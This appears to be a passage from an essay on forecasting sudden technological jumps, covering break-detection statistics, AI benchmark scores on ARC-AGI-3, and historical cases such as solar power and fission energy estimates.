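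It is also unclear whether the pace changed suddenly in 2024 or has been rising all along. The usual statistical tests for a break assume that the trend is straight on either side of it. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a climate paper, proves that, given enough data, these tests will therefore report a break even in a curve that bends smoothly upwards. The same problem may affect *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), which finds breaks in AI patenting around 2010 and 2011. In any case, patents measure inventive activity, not how well the inventions work.

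The sharpest recent rise in AI scores is on a narrow test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People could solve all of them, but the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

By the definition used here, the July score cannot be called a discontinuity, because one earlier record does not make a trend. The September score came about three months earlier than a straight line through the previous two scores would predict, and about three weeks later than an exponential would. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9 per cent on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a system to the test. The 62.7 per cent score used the foundation's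 standard harness, while the higher score used one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

A narrow test can turn steady improvement into a sudden rise. In an invented puzzle that requires 50 correct steps in a row, a system that gets 90 per cent of steps right will almost always fail:

at 90 per cent per step: 0.90⁵⁰ = 0.5 per cent of puzzles solved

at 99 per cent per step: 0.99⁵⁰ = 61 per cent of puzzles solved

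ARC-AGI-3 does not calculate its scores this way, but when scores on any test start near zero and end at 100 per cent, a trend has little time to form in between. A sudden rise on such a test can still matter in practice if a job depends on completing every step.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to find in a field that moves this fast. At a doubling time of 131 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, so a system ten years ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 would have to complete tasks that take a person about 150,000 years. AI could therefore change abruptly by any ordinary standard without producing a discontinuity as large as those AI Impacts counted.

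### What gives warning

Extrapolation has worked best when, as with solar panels, many people were improving the same thing in small steps and later improvements came from the same source as earlier ones. Forecasters can also use extrapolation to anticipate a new technology, provided they track the progress of that technology rather than the one it competes with. For example, they could have seen signs of the first non-stop Atlantic flight in the trend in aeroplanes' range, but not in the trend in ships' speed.

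Physical reasoning does better than trend extrapolation when a new device relies on something the past data don't cover. Calculations from atomic masses gave the energy of fission to within about 15 per cent, while the trend in explosives was wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. The speed a long-range missile needs can be calculated from the distance it must cover. But supposed limits need as much scrutiny as trends. The cost floors for solar power were guesses, and the accepted theory of superconductors suggested a maximum superconducting temperature far below that of YBCO.

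Neither method could have dated the discovery of fission, but a forecaster can still allow for such a discovery by treating it as a separate possibility. Suppose the forecaster of 1925 had given atomic energy a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming usable in a weapon by 1945. That is about 10³⁴ times the chance implied by the trend in explosives, so it would have accounted for almost all of the forecast probability of a very large jump. To improve that estimate, the forecaster would have had to study radioactivity and how often people had managed to release energy they knew was there, instead of collecting more records of gunpowder and nitroglycerin.
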